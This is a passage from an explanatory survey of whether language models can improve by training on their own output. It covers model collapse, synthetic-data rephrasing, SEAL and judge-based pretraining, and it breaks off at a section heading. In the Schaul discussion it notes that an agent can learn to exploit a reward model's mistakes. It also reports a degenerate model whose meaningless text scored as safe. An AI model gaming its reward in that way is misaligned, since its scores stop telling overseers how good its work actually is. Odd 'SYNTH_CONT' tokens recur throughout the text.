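In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, Schaul (2024), a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more optimistic about what a system can achieve without outside information. Schaul imagines a system that nothing enters or leaves. An outside observer measures the performance of an agent learning inside the system but cannot pass the result back in. The agent must therefore learn from a substitute for that measurement within the system, such as a reward function or a critic. Schaul argues that the agent can master any desired capability under three conditions.

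The feedback must contain enough information to learn from and stay aligned with what the observer wants. Reinforcement learning can correct an agent's behaviour when the feedback is right, but it has no way to fix wrong feedback. The agent's data must also have broad coverage, which depends largely on what the agent itself produces. A critic that always ranks the better answer higher is no help if the agent never produces that answer. The remaining condition is scale, or enough memory and computing power, which Schaul mostly sets aside because he assumes both will keep growing.

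He presents the conditions as necessary for self-improvement. He also argues that they are sufficient, relying largely on the record of reinforcement learning, in which more experience and computation have repeatedly solved problems that once seemed out of reach. His examples include backgammon, Go, StarCraft and competition mathematics, all of which have dependable scores. In fields without such a score, a developer would mainly need to invent feedback that stays aligned.

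Schaul illustrates the idea with a search for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved conjecture connected to the distribution of prime numbers. The system contains an agent that reads and writes mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean, and a collection C of theorems and conjectures. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each new verified proof of a statement in C. It can also formulate intermediate results and store them in a second collection, L, which starts empty.

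The agent begins by proving what it can. Over time it may learn to break theorems into smaller steps and to write intermediate results it can reuse. As L grows, the agent can reach more of C, until the verified results include a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the observer stops the system.

The set-up doesn't guarantee that ending. The hypothesis may be false, or it may have no proof from the axioms that the checker accepts. If a proof exists, the checker will confirm it once the agent finds it, but doesn't show the agent how to find it. The reward counts only proofs of statements in C, so the agent has to discover for itself which intermediate results will be useful later. A system that stops making such discoveries would fail on coverage even with perfect feedback.

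A simple program could also find any proof that exists by listing all possible texts in order of length and passing each to the checker. Like minimax, this method needs no learning, but it would take impossibly long. The agent's training is valuable because it could shorten the search.

### Where the system's boundary lies

Schaul uses "closed" in a different sense from the proof that a closed loop cannot gain information, so his claim only appears to contradict it. His closed system includes both the agent and the proof checker, whereas the one in the proof includes only the model. The checker's verdicts do not depend on the model's current state, so his mathematical example is an open loop in the information-theoretic sense, and the bound allows the model to improve.

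The bound still holds for Schaul's system as a whole, as it does for AlphaZero together with its rules. Training changes how many of the axioms' consequences the agent can use in a limited time, which is the kind of change epiplexity is meant to measure.

The disagreement becomes real if the system's only critic is the model itself, or a judge that developers keep retraining on the model's outputs. The model might still learn to give quickly the answers it first reached through long calculations, if those calculations are mostly right. But it would have no independent way to detect an error it makes consistently, so the system could fail Schaul's requirement for aligned feedback without detecting the failure.

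### Many language games

Schaul acknowledges that mathematics avoids most of the difficulty with feedback. To go further, he proposes that agents play language games, a term from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. He defines a language game as a set of rules, expressible in code, for an exchange in which one or more players read and write language and each receives a numerical score at the end. Language games can include debates, negotiations, and contests in which one player tries to make another break its rules.

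He recommends many narrow games over a single general one, because a designer can write a reliable score for a narrow game but would struggle to write one for good use of language as a whole. A larger process would choose which games the agent plays, and a "meta-critic" would then keep those that prove beneficial overall and drop the rest. The meta-critic could judge a game after the agent has played it for a while, which may be easier than judging every answer or designing each game perfectly in advance.

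This moves the feedback problem to a higher level without removing it. A negotiation game can reliably record who got the better deal, but deciding whether practice at it makes a better general assistant requires a standard from outside the game. Schaul notes that a sample of the tasks the observer cares about could guide that decision. Someone would have to supply the sample, which would bring human judgement into the system.

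Schaul doubts that any method used to train language models when he wrote could give his closed system good enough feedback. Predicting the next token is firmly based on real text, but it only loosely matches what users want and offers no guidance beyond that text. Human preferences are aligned by definition, but a system that collects them is no longer closed. A reward model trained on past preferences keeps the system closed, but the agent can learn to exploit the model's mistakes, which grow more likely as the agent's answers diverge from the ones people rated.

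He also suggests that agents could eventually write new games for themselves, and leaves open whether a measure such as learning progress could be used to decide which of these are worth playing. Su and colleagues ran a small test of that idea using text instead of games. They started with two copies of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. One copy generated text and the other trained on it. The generator's reward was the fall in the learner's loss on a sample of the text generated so far, which approximates the gain in epiplexity. This stage used no verifier or new human text.

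The learner's average score on seven language tasks, after the usual fine-tuning on each, rose from 73.9 to 76.7. Text from an untrained generator raised the average to 76.0, so the reward accounts for at most a small part of the gain. About 2.2 of the 2.8 points came from a single task, on which the original model's results varied widely between runs. The learner also became worse at predicting real text.

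Other rewards failed more visibly. When Su and colleagues rewarded predictable text, 47% of the generator's four-token sequences were repeats, compared with 3% in real text. When they rewarded the learner's progress on the newest batch alone, the generator drifted towards noise. The epiplexity reward kept the text closer to natural language, but the procedure produced essentially no improvement when both models started from random parameters. It depended on what GPT-2 had already learned from human text, whereas AlphaZero began with random parameters and the rules of chess.

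## Experiments that retrain models on their own unchecked output

A model that trains only on text from its own earlier versions cannot, on average, gain information about the world, but the proofs do not establish how quickly it gets worse. To find out, researchers train a model on human data, use it to generate a new dataset, train the next model on that dataset, and repeat. In the simplest experiments, nobody checks the generated data before the next model trains on it.

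### How small losses add up

Suppose one sentence in 1,000 mentions a certain rare disease. A sample of 1,000 sentences contains one mention on average, but the chance that it contains none is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the sample contains none and the next model reproduces its frequencies, the disease will never appear in the output of that model or its successors. If the sample contains two mentions, the disease will appear twice as often, but the next sample may still miss it. The chance that the disease has disappeared from the output is about 73% after five rounds and 84% after ten.

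Continuous quantities lose variety in a similar way. If you draw 100 values from a normal distribution (a bell curve), fit a new bell curve to them by maximum likelihood, and draw the next 100 values from the fitted curve, each new curve has on average 99% of the variance of the one before. The variance shrinks because the fit measures the spread of the values around their own average, which lies closer to them than the true average does. After 100 rounds, the average variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original.

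The median run keeps only about 13% of the original variance. The average is higher because a few runs in which the variance happened to grow pull it up. Correcting the bias in the variance estimate would hold the average at 100%, but the median run would still fall to about 36%. The centre of the curve also drifts, and after 100 rounds it is typically 0.8 of the original standard deviation from its starting point.

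The loss is slower with larger samples. With 10,000 values a round instead of 100, the average variance after 100 rounds is still 99% of the original. Larger samples protect rare content less than they protect variance, because text always contains something rarer. In a sample of a billion sentences, a fact that appears once in a billion has the same 37% chance of being absent.

### The first experiments

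*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) brought this problem to wide attention. Shumailov and colleagues named it model collapse and found that training indiscriminately on model-generated content irreversibly damaged the models. They observed collapse in language models and in two simpler kinds of model: variational autoencoders, which learn to compress data and regenerate it, and mixtures of several bell curves.

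The researchers retrained OPT-125M, a small Meta language model with 125 million parameters, on its own outputs. After several rounds, the model responded to a prompt about historical architecture with text about rabbits, as ITPro recounts in *What is model collapse and why is it a risk*.

Alemohammad and colleagues had reported a similar decline in image generators in 2023. They compared retraining with no real images after the first round, with the same set of real images every round, and with fresh real images every round. Without enough fresh real images, either the quality or the variety of the output fell from round to round.

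### How much of the damage came from the sampling software

The mathematics of sampling predicts a gradual loss, but in some experiments language models produced heavily repetitive text within a few rounds of retraining. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) traced one cause of this repetition to the software that generates the text.

A language model chooses each token partly at random. Researchers often give the software a seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws, so that they can repeat an experiment exactly. When vLLM, a program for running language models, receives one seed for a batch of prompts, it uses the same draws for every prompt. The draws then favour the same tokens at the same positions in unrelated texts. Training on these texts makes those tokens more likely, and if the next round uses the same seed, the same draws favour them again.

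Liu and Han tested eight models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. In each round, a model continued 4,200 openings of Wikipedia paragraphs, a filter kept 2,100 of the results, and a fresh copy of the original model trained on them. They then changed only how they assigned the seeds. For one model, StableLM-2-1.6B, the share of four-word sequences that were unique started at 98% or more and ended as follows:

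| Every prompt gets the same draws | The draws repeat every round | Unique four-word sequences after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 15% |
| Yes | No | 96% |
| No | Yes | 99.8% |
| No | No | 99.9% |

The rapid loss required both conditions. Seven of the eight models fell to between 4.5% and 38% when both were in place, but all seven stayed at 98% or above when each prompt had its own seed.

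After three rounds of training with the repeated seed, Liu and Han gave StableLM-2-1.6B a separate seed for each prompt, and most of the variety in its output returned. But one phrase still opened 46% of its texts, because training had changed the model's parameters to favour it.

Liu and Han did not check which of the well-known collapse results used a repeated seed, so their finding does not overturn those results. But they found the pattern in one peer-reviewed study of Gemma-2-27B, a larger model from Google. In the data released for one of the study's rounds, three quarters of the entries were texts that each appeared 54 to 60 times.

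Removing the repeated seed did not make self-training safe either. Five of the eight models drifted slowly, and after three rounds their text ranged from a third harder to about twice as hard for another language model to predict. The other three became incoherent. One of them, Granite-3.3-2B, produced jumbled words in the second round and long runs of brackets and punctuation in the third. Most of these results come from a single run per setting, and Liu and Han did not test whether another training recipe would have kept the three models coherent.

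### Replacing real data or adding to it

In many of these experiments, each new dataset replaces the previous one, so real data disappears after the first round. A developer could instead keep the real data and add generated data to it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in 2024 that adding data this way changes the result. Linear regression shows why.

Linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of inputs. The first model trains on T real examples with d inputs each, whose labels contain random noise of variance σ². If the inputs follow independent standard normal distributions, the model's expected squared error from misjudging the weights is

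E₁ = σ²d / (T − d − 1)

In every later round, the current model labels the T inputs again, fresh noise is added, and the next model trains on the result. Write wₙ for the weights of the nth model, and eₙ for the error that the noise in round n would cause in a fit to that batch alone. If each batch replaces the last, then

wₙ = wₙ₋₁ + eₙ

Each round adds an independent error of the same expected size, so after n rounds the expected squared error is nE₁.

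If the batches accumulate, the nth model trains on n batches of equal size. The previous model is already the best fit to the first n − 1 of them, so the new batch moves the weights only 1/n as far:

wₙ = wₙ₋₁ + eₙ/n

The expected squared error is now E₁(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²). This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

| Models trained | Error with replacement | Error with accumulation |
|---|---|---|
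| 1 | 1 × E₁ | 1 × E₁ |
| 2 | 2 × E₁ | 1.25 × E₁ |
| 10 | 10 × E₁ | 1.55 × E₁ |
| 100 | 100 × E₁ | 1.63 × E₁ |

By the hundredth model, only 1% of the data is real, yet the error has risen by less than two thirds. That model trains on 100 times as much data as the first, which is a drawback of accumulating data. Every model after the first is also worse than the first on average.

Dohmatob and colleagues reached a less reassuring conclusion in 2025: even a small share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. A simple average shows how this can happen. Suppose that someone estimates the mean of a quantity with a standard deviation of 1, and that 1% of the data comes from a generator whose values are too high by 1 on average. The estimate will be too high by 0.01 however much data there is. With N examples, its expected squared error is about

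0.0001 + 1/N

The second term is larger up to about 10,000 examples, and more data helps. With a million examples, the error is about 0.000101, roughly 100 times the error from a million real examples.

The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions and use different standards. In the regression, the errors of successive rounds are independent and average zero, so later batches dilute them. In the example of the mean, the generator's error is always in the same direction, and its output remains a fixed share of the data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked whether error grows without limit over many rounds, whereas Dohmatob and colleagues asked whether more data still brings the error towards zero. A developer who adds a consistently biased model's output to a growing dataset could therefore avoid runaway collapse but still gain much less from the extra data than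 its size suggests.

In *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026), King's College London announced research suggesting that a single real data point from outside could be enough to prevent collapse in some simple statistical models. Gulf News notes in *How AI cannibalism could affect ChatGPT and other AI tools* that the researchers tested only simple models, not full AI systems.

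The bell curve makes the claim plausible. If each round combines 100 generated values with one fresh real value, the average variance settles at about two thirds of the true variance instead of falling towards zero. With a million generated values, it settles at about the same level but takes far longer. The real value prevents collapse but doesn't make the model accurate, because the curve's centre is still typically more than half a standard deviation from the true centre.

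*Silent Collapse* (Zhang, 2026), a preprint by a single researcher, shows a similar effect in GPT-2, a language model about the size of OPT-125M. Zhang trained the model for ten rounds on its own output, with and without 10% real text. The table gives its perplexity on real text, which measures how well it predicts the next token (lower is better). Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token on a fixed set of examples.

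| Round | Entropy, no real text | Perplexity, no real text | Entropy, 10% real text | Perplexity, 10% real text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 | 1.69 | 32.9 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 50.1 | 1.79 | 33.8 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 208.0 | 2.21 | 29.7 |

With 10% real text, the model ended slightly better than it started, but the real text could account for the gain, so this is not evidence of self-improvement.

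### Signs that ordinary measures miss

In the run without real text, perplexity improved for two rounds while entropy was already falling. Zhang calls this silent collapse and argues that developers who watch only perplexity will notice the problem too late. In five further runs on a collection of simple stories, entropy had typically fallen below half its starting value by round four and perplexity had exceeded five times its lowest value by round six. The fall in entropy came first in all five runs.

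Models also became harder to repair in later rounds. Zhang briefly trained copies of one model from different rounds on a mixture with 0.5% real text. The copy from round two recovered to a perplexity of 64, but the copy from round eight only to 124. With 10% real text and four times as much training, copies from every tested round recovered to between 37 and 41. The defects were therefore largely reversible with enough real text.

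Falling entropy is an ambiguous sign of collapse, because a model that is learning normally also becomes more certain. In the GPT-2 run that collapsed in Zhang's own experiments, an alarm set at half the starting entropy would have come late, since entropy first fell below that level in round four, when perplexity had already doubled from its lowest point. The same alarm would have been false in the run with 10% real text, which crossed the threshold in round two and then recovered.

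Measures of variety can in turn miss a loss of quality. When Granite-3.3-2B began to write strings of punctuation, its output still scored as almost perfectly diverse on Liu and Han's count of unique sequences, because each string differed from the others. Perplexity did reveal the problem in that case. Experimenters therefore need to measure both the variety and the quality of the text.

### Code models with different filters

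Developers rarely train on everything a model writes, so *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) tested whether simple filters would prevent the decline in four code models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. In each of five rounds, a model wrote programs from a fixed set of prompts, a filter selected 5,000 of the programs, and the model trained on those.

One filter accepted programs that compiled, meaning Python could read them as valid code. Another required at least 50 tokens and limited repetition. Two other filters relied on the model. One kept the programs that were most predictable to the model, and the other had the model score each program as good or bad. The table gives the share of problems the models solved in one attempt on HumanEval+, a set of programming tasks with automatic tests. For each type of filter, it shows the version that ended with the highest score.

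| Model | Before | After, no filter | After, outside filter | After, model's own filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Code Llama-7B | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 13.4% |

Every model finished well below its starting score. The models' own filters gave the best results in three of the four cases, but not on MBPP+, another set of programming tasks. There, StarCoder2 and Code Llama both did best with no filter.

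Song and colleagues conclude that stable recursive training needs verification from outside the model. Their data are consistent with this but do not test it, because neither outside filter checked whether a program did what the prompt asked. In the fifth round, the compilation filter raised the share of Qwen2.5-Coder's selected programs that ran successfully from 33% to 90%, but the model's score was still almost three quarters below its original level. A program that adds two numbers when it should multiply them will still compile. The filter therefore provided outside information only about whether code was valid, while the models were losing the ability to write correct code.

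### Changing how a model learns from generated text

Another approach changes the training method instead of the data. *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* (Parker, 2026) reports on a study in *npj Artificial Intelligence* based on the observation that models are overconfident about the text they generate. The study's method, truncated cross-entropy, ignores tokens that the model already predicts with near certainty, so the model learns mainly from the less predictable ones.

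With this method, the share of synthetic text in the training data could be more than 2.3 times as high before models showed the effects of collapse. Parker notes that this delays collapse but does not eliminate it. The method also doesn't require labels showing which texts came from a model, which would be an advantage on web data of unknown origin.

Ignoring some tokens adds no outside information, so the method can only slow the loss of what the data already contained. It also gives surprising tokens the same emphasis whether they reflect rare facts worth keeping or mistakes by the previous model.

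### How much of the web is AI-written

Developers take much of their training text from the web, so they could unintentionally retrain models on unchecked AI output. The largest recent measurement, reported in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), covers more than 5 million web pages from 2019 to 2026. The share containing AI-generated text rose from near zero before 2022 to nearly 25% in August 2026. This estimate combines several detection tools and corrects for their false positives and false negatives.

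Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found a much lower figure in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a study for the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation. They sampled 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026 and found significant signs of AI authorship in 10%. The two studies used different detectors and may have set different thresholds for counting text as AI-written. Pew's restriction to English does not explain its lower figure, because the larger study found more AI text in English than in other languages.

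The result can depend heavily on what counts as AI-generated. ITPro reports that in a 2025 count of 900,000 English-language pages by Ahrefs, a company that sells search-engine tools, 2.5% were purely AI-generated and another 71.7% mixed human and AI writing. The 25% estimate has the best correction for detector errors, but all these figures describe pages that a detector flagged, not the share of all words that a model wrote.

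Newer pages contain much more AI text. Among pages in the July 2026 sample dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, 35% showed signs of AI authorship. This estimate is less reliable than the 10% figure, because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date and they are not a random selection.

AI text is also unevenly spread. Bestvater and colleagues found it on about 10% of .com pages in 2026 but on only about 1% of .edu and .gov pages. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* found the least AI text on the pages most central in the network of links between sites. A developer who prefers well-connected or official sources will therefore collect less AI text than the overall figures suggest.

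### Whether real training resembles the experiments

Old human-written pages stay online alongside new AI-written ones, so the AI-written share is much lower in the whole sample than among recent pages. Common Crawl has kept copies of the web since 2008, so developers can still train on text from before ChatGPT. People also continue to publish new writing, whereas in the regression example only the first batch of data was real. By the tenth model in that example, 90% of the data was synthetic, far above any of these estimates of the share of pages written wholly by AI.

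The web only partly resembles accumulation, however, because developers choose how to weight its pages. A model needs recent text to learn about recent events, and AI writing is most common in recent text. If many models share the same bias, the pages they write could also add a consistent error like the one in Dohmatob and colleagues' result, which accumulation does not remove.

In *SynthSentry*, Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026) looked for harm from mixed data of this kind. They built a tool that uses a text collection's vocabulary, its rare phrases and how far several small language models disagree about it to estimate how contaminated it is. When they trained a model on contaminated text, they found no loss of accuracy that they could attribute to the contamination. They also found that discarding too much suspect text could do harm. Their test was small, and its synthetic text came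 from a single generation of models or from handwritten templates, so it does not show what would happen after many rounds of retraining.

AI-written pages can also affect a model that nobody retrains, because many chatbots search the web and base their answers on the pages they find. Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, simulated this by turning a model's answers into articles and placing them among the sources for its next answers. In 1,216 of 1,528 simulations (79.6%), the model ended up giving essentially the same answer every time. A single article of its own could be enough to start this, because the models cited their own writing more often than other sources, even when the researchers controlled for quality. The simulations did not include people continuing to publish new articles. Druck and Smith work for a marketing firm with an interest in how chatbots cite pages.

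The training experiments also differ from practice in other ways. Most use models of between 100 million and 7 billion parameters, and many run for ten rounds or fewer, so they offer little evidence about how larger models would behave over more rounds. Many fine-tune an existing model on a few thousand short texts, whereas developers pretrain on trillions of tokens from many sources. The simplest experiments train the model on all its outputs, including the wrong ones. The filters added by Liu and Han and by Song and colleagues removed some poor text but did not check whether the rest was correct. Developers usually select training text more carefully, and they often have a model rewrite human text instead of writing from scratch.

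## Experiments with text that models rewrite or compose

A developer with too little fresh text can have a model rewrite each human-written page into several new ones, or have it compose textbooks on chosen topics. Rewriting is safer than retraining on unchecked output because the content still comes from a person. Both methods often improve the model that trains on the text, but much of their input comes from people and other models.

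| Method | People supply | Another model supplies | The model in training supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composing textbooks and exercises | Topics and instructions | The text, including its facts | Nothing |
| Rephrasing web pages | The pages and the instructions | The new wording | Nothing |
| Expanding a few documents into many | The documents and the instructions | New text that links their subjects | Nothing |
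| Bootstrapped pretraining | The documents | No text | New documents related to the old ones |
| Study notes (SEAL) | Passages, instructions, and questions with answers | Marks for the model's answers | The notes |
| Judged continuations (Self-Improving Pretraining) | Web text and instructions | Verdicts and some rewrites | The continuations |

### From textbooks to linked documents

Microsoft's Phi models made training on composed text popular. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar et al., 2023) describes the first, phi-1, which was trained on about a billion tokens of Python textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5. It was also trained on 6 billion tokens of existing code and web text that a classifier trained on GPT-4's ratings had selected for educational value. The model had only 1.3 billion parameters but solved 50.6% of the programming problems in HumanEval. Since larger models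 wrote the textbooks and guided the selection, much of phi-1's training was distillation.

A student model can still outperform its teacher. Microsoft describes GPT-4o as the teacher of Phi-4, a 2024 model with 14 billion parameters, but Phi-4 scored higher on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. Microsoft also selected answers by majority vote and ran generated code against tests, which may explain part of the advantage.

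Rephrasing relies less on the other model's knowledge because the facts come from the original text, though the model can introduce errors as it rewrites. In *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), Maini and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model rewrite web pages in several styles, such as an encyclopaedia article or a series of questions and answers. They reported that adding the rewritten pages to the originals made pretraining about three times as fast.

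Rewording a small specialised collection is not enough, because a model learns little from a fact that appears in only one context. Zitong Yang and colleagues addressed this in *Synthetic Continued Pretraining* (2025) by listing the people, places and ideas in each document and having GPT-4 Turbo write about how pairs and triples of them are related. A document with 20 items has 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, so the method can produce far more text than it starts with. The researchers expanded 1.3 million tokens of books and articles into 455 million. After training on the expanded text, Llama 3 8B correctly answered 56% of questions about the collection without access to it, up from 39%. Training on the original documents alone did not improve its score. GPT-4 Turbo may have added knowledge of its own as well as connecting the items.

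Bootstrapped pretraining, one of the methods in *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), produces training text without a stronger teacher model or prompts written by people. A model trains on a fixed collection of documents, learns from pairs of related documents to write one given the other, and then generates new documents as extra training text. In tests with models of 3 and 6 billion parameters, this worked better than repeating the original documents. The result fits the idea that computation can make existing information easier to use, though everything the model learned about the world still came from the collection. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) takes a different approach, pretraining on the outputs of generated programs.

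### Prompts, generators and sources

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) made the most systematic comparison of rephrasing methods in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* They generated over a trillion tokens, varying the instructions, the rewriting model and the source pages. In each main test, they trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model from scratch on 21 billion tokens, half rephrased and half original. The table shows how much the trained model's average score on 12 benchmarks depended on the instructions when Gemma 3 1B rewrote the same pages each time.

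| Instruction to the rewriting model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Write a mathematical word problem with a worked solution | 15.31 |
| Arrange the content in a table and add a question | 14.83 |
| Write varied questions and answers | 14.58 |
| Write a list of frequently asked questions | 14.45 |
| Write a step-by-step tutorial | 14.30 |
| No rewriting (DCLM, the best web collection tested) | 13.77 |
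| Paraphrase in the style of Wikipedia | 13.14 |
| Extract the knowledge as a textbook passage | 11.81 |

Repeated runs varied by 0.16 to 0.49 points, which makes the order of neighbouring rows uncertain but is too small to explain the 3.5-point gap between the top and bottom rows. Most of the older instructions did no better than good web text.

A larger generator helped only up to about a billion parameters. The next table gives scores for the word-problem instruction with five sizes of Gemma 3, Google's family of open models.

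| Size of the generator | Student with 1.2 billion parameters | Student with 6.2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 270 million | 13.80 | 14.39 |
| 1 billion | 15.31 | 16.85 |
| 4 billion | 15.06 | 16.69 |
| 12 billion | 14.68 | 17.06 |
| 27 billion | 14.76 | 16.69 |

A 4-billion-parameter model did improve results for one complicated instruction, which required the generator to plan before rewriting. In general, however, the generator's model family mattered more than its size. SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, averaged 16.55 across the researchers' four new formats, while five other families of similar size scored between 14.49 and 15.54. Niklaus and colleagues attribute this to SmolLM2's earlier fine-tuning, which included rewriting tasks.

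Rephrasing also made poor pages useful. A student trained only on high-quality pages scored 11.82. When tutorials written from low-quality pages replaced half of that text, the score rose to 12.99. Students still did better with some original text, scoring 14.30 when half the text was original and 12.32 with tutorials alone.

Part of these gains may reflect the format of the tests. Models trained on tables scored 18.7 points higher on a question-and-answer reading test, but lower than the web-text baseline on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday situation. Niklaus and colleagues distinguish better data from data that resembles the benchmarks.

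The finding about size does not mean that a model can teach itself. Each generator had already finished pretraining and fine-tuning, while the students started from random parameters and trained on only 21 billion tokens. A small model that has learned to restructure text can help train a new one, but no student in these experiments wrote text to train another model.

A fixed instruction also ignores what the student already knows. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* instead trains the rewriter with a reward that depends partly on the current model. For an original text x and a rewritten version x̃, the reward is

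r = λ₁ · quality(x̃) + λ₂ · faithfulness(x, x̃) + λ₃ · influence(x̃)

The weights λ set how much each term counts. Faithfulness measures whether the new text stays true to the source, and influence estimates how much it would help the current model learn. In each round, the rewriter produces another version of the same collection of human text, and the developer adds it to the training data without discarding earlier versions. The human text therefore remains available for training and for checking faithfulness.

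### A model that writes its own study notes

In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues describe SEAL, a method in which a model writes its own training text. The model reads a passage and lists several of its implications. A copy of the model trains on this list and then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. SEAL compares several lists for each passage and trains the model to write more like the list that led to the most correct answers.

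The researchers tested SEAL on Qwen2.5-7B with encyclopaedia passages that the model could understand when shown them but could not recall afterwards. They ran two rounds of training with 50 passages each. The table shows the share of questions the model then answered correctly after studying either one passage or 200 together.

| Text the model trained on | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
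| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and the model's untrained notes | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and the model's notes after SEAL training | 47.0% | 43.8% |

The model's own notes helped even before SEAL training, so it could already restate the passage in a form that was easier to learn from. SEAL training added 7.3 points with one passage and 2.8 with 200. After it, the model's notes worked better than those of GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, but GPT-4.1 had not been trained on which notes worked best for this model.

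SEAL is an open loop because the passages supplied outside facts and the reward during training depended on existing questions with reference answers. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while the passage is still in its context. This would extend the method to text without ready-made questions, and the model would then also choose what is worth knowing.

Further rounds brought diminishing returns. When the model studied one passage after another, it gradually forgot the earlier ones. The method also takes a lot of computation, because scoring each set of notes means training and testing a copy of the model, which took 30 to 45 seconds.

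People also wrote SEAL's instruction for taking notes. To see whether a model could replace it, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, had Qwen3-8B design its own instructions and choose some training settings. The better of two versions started from an archive containing four human instructions, and its accuracy peaked at 45.1%. The best human instruction, which just asked for several rewrites of the passage, reached 50.3%. In both versions, the model's instructions soon became nearly alike, and the archive sometimes sped this up.

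### A stronger model as judge

In January 2026, researchers at Meta introduced Self-Improving Pretraining, which makes the model's own writing part of pretraining. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) split web documents into an opening and the next 128 tokens. The model being trained writes several continuations of the opening. A judge compares them with one another and, in some versions, with the original continuation or a rewrite by a stronger model. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the best continuation and less likely to produce the worst.

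In one comparison, the researchers trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Llama model using two different judges. The model scored 84.3 for generation quality when trained with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, and 72.1 when trained with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that they had fine-tuned for judging.

These scores are win rates. The trained model and the original model each continued 1,000 passages, and GPT-OSS-120B chose the better continuation of each pair. A score of 84.3 means that it chose the trained model's text about 84% of the time, while a model no better than the original would score 50. Because GPT-OSS-120B was also used as a judge in training, some of its advantage over the Llama judge could come from the trained model learning its preferences. On standard tests with fixed answers, the original model averaged 47.6%, the model trained with the Llama judge 49.6%, and the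 model trained with GPT-OSS-120B 51.1%. The larger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, therefore also produced the better model on these tests, but by a much smaller margin.

The judge was essential. When the model trained on a single continuation of its own with no judge, its win rate fell to 2% and its standard score to 29.5%. Its safety score rose to 99.5% because it wrote meaningless strings of words and symbols that contained nothing harmful.

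Tan and colleagues argue that their results are not simply distillation, since their small model, when trained for safety and quality, outperformed an ordinary Llama model with 8 billion parameters. But that larger model lacked the fine-tuning that made the judges good at recognising safe and coherent text. The researchers say the judge typically comes from an earlier cycle of self-improvement, but in these experiments it was an existing model trained by other means. They did not test whether the improved model could serve as the judge for the next one.

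The same team also used a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, to insert reasoning steps into pretraining text. Llama-3-8B trained on this text and then practised writing its own steps, which GPT-OSS-120B judged. After a final stage of reinforcement learning on mathematics, Llama-3-8B averaged 38% on five reasoning benchmarks, compared with 12% for a model that had only the final stage.

### Whether the gains depend on human design

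Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, draw the general conclusion from results like these that self-improvement probably succeeds because human-designed procedures bring in outside intelligence. They tested what happens without such procedures, using OLMo-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, larger than those in most collapse experiments. In each of three rounds, a model generated a billion tokens and then trained on them. The model generated text either without a prompt or by continuing the first 3 or 64 tokens of a real document.

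Average scores on six benchmarks fell in every setting. The 7-billion-parameter model started at 59.9 and ended between 58.4 and 59.0, while the larger model fell from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6. In a one-round test, selecting texts by how predictable they were to the model at best kept the score from falling. The decline was slow compared with the collapses in smaller models, but there was no sign of self-improvement.

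The comparison with real text is less clear. One round of training on real text from a high-quality collection raised the smaller model's average to 60.6 but left the larger model's at 65.3. Because the larger model did not improve even with good data, its failure to improve on its own text is weaker evidence against that text. It still did worse with its own text, which lowered its average to 64.5.

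The claim about human design is an inference from other work, because Nakamura and colleagues never compared their simple procedure with a carefully designed one. Niklaus and colleagues' results partly support it, since changing only the instruction moved their scores by 3.5 points. Bootstrapped pretraining is a counterexample for prompts, but it still depends on human documents and a human-designed procedure.

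Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) report another partial exception in *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*. They had small models generate text from an empty prompt and trained them on it without selecting for quality. Qwen2.5-0.5B improved at reasoning, mathematics and code, though its largest gain in mathematics soon faded. LLaMA-3.2-1B did not improve at mathematics and became worse at code. The researchers changed their models much less than Nakamura and colleagues did, training on 5 million tokens of generated text at a far lower learning rate, and they used only one round of generation. They conclude that the training brought out abilities the model already had, which is close to sharpening.

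Qwen2.5-0.5B learned most from its own text. Text from Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model from the same series, was the next most useful, followed by text from the newer and stronger Qwen3-8B. Text from LLaMA-3.2-1B often made the model worse. The value of generated text therefore depended on the model being trained as well as the model that wrote it. Neither the text's similarity to the benchmarks nor its predictability to the model being trained explained the difference.

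### Sameness across models

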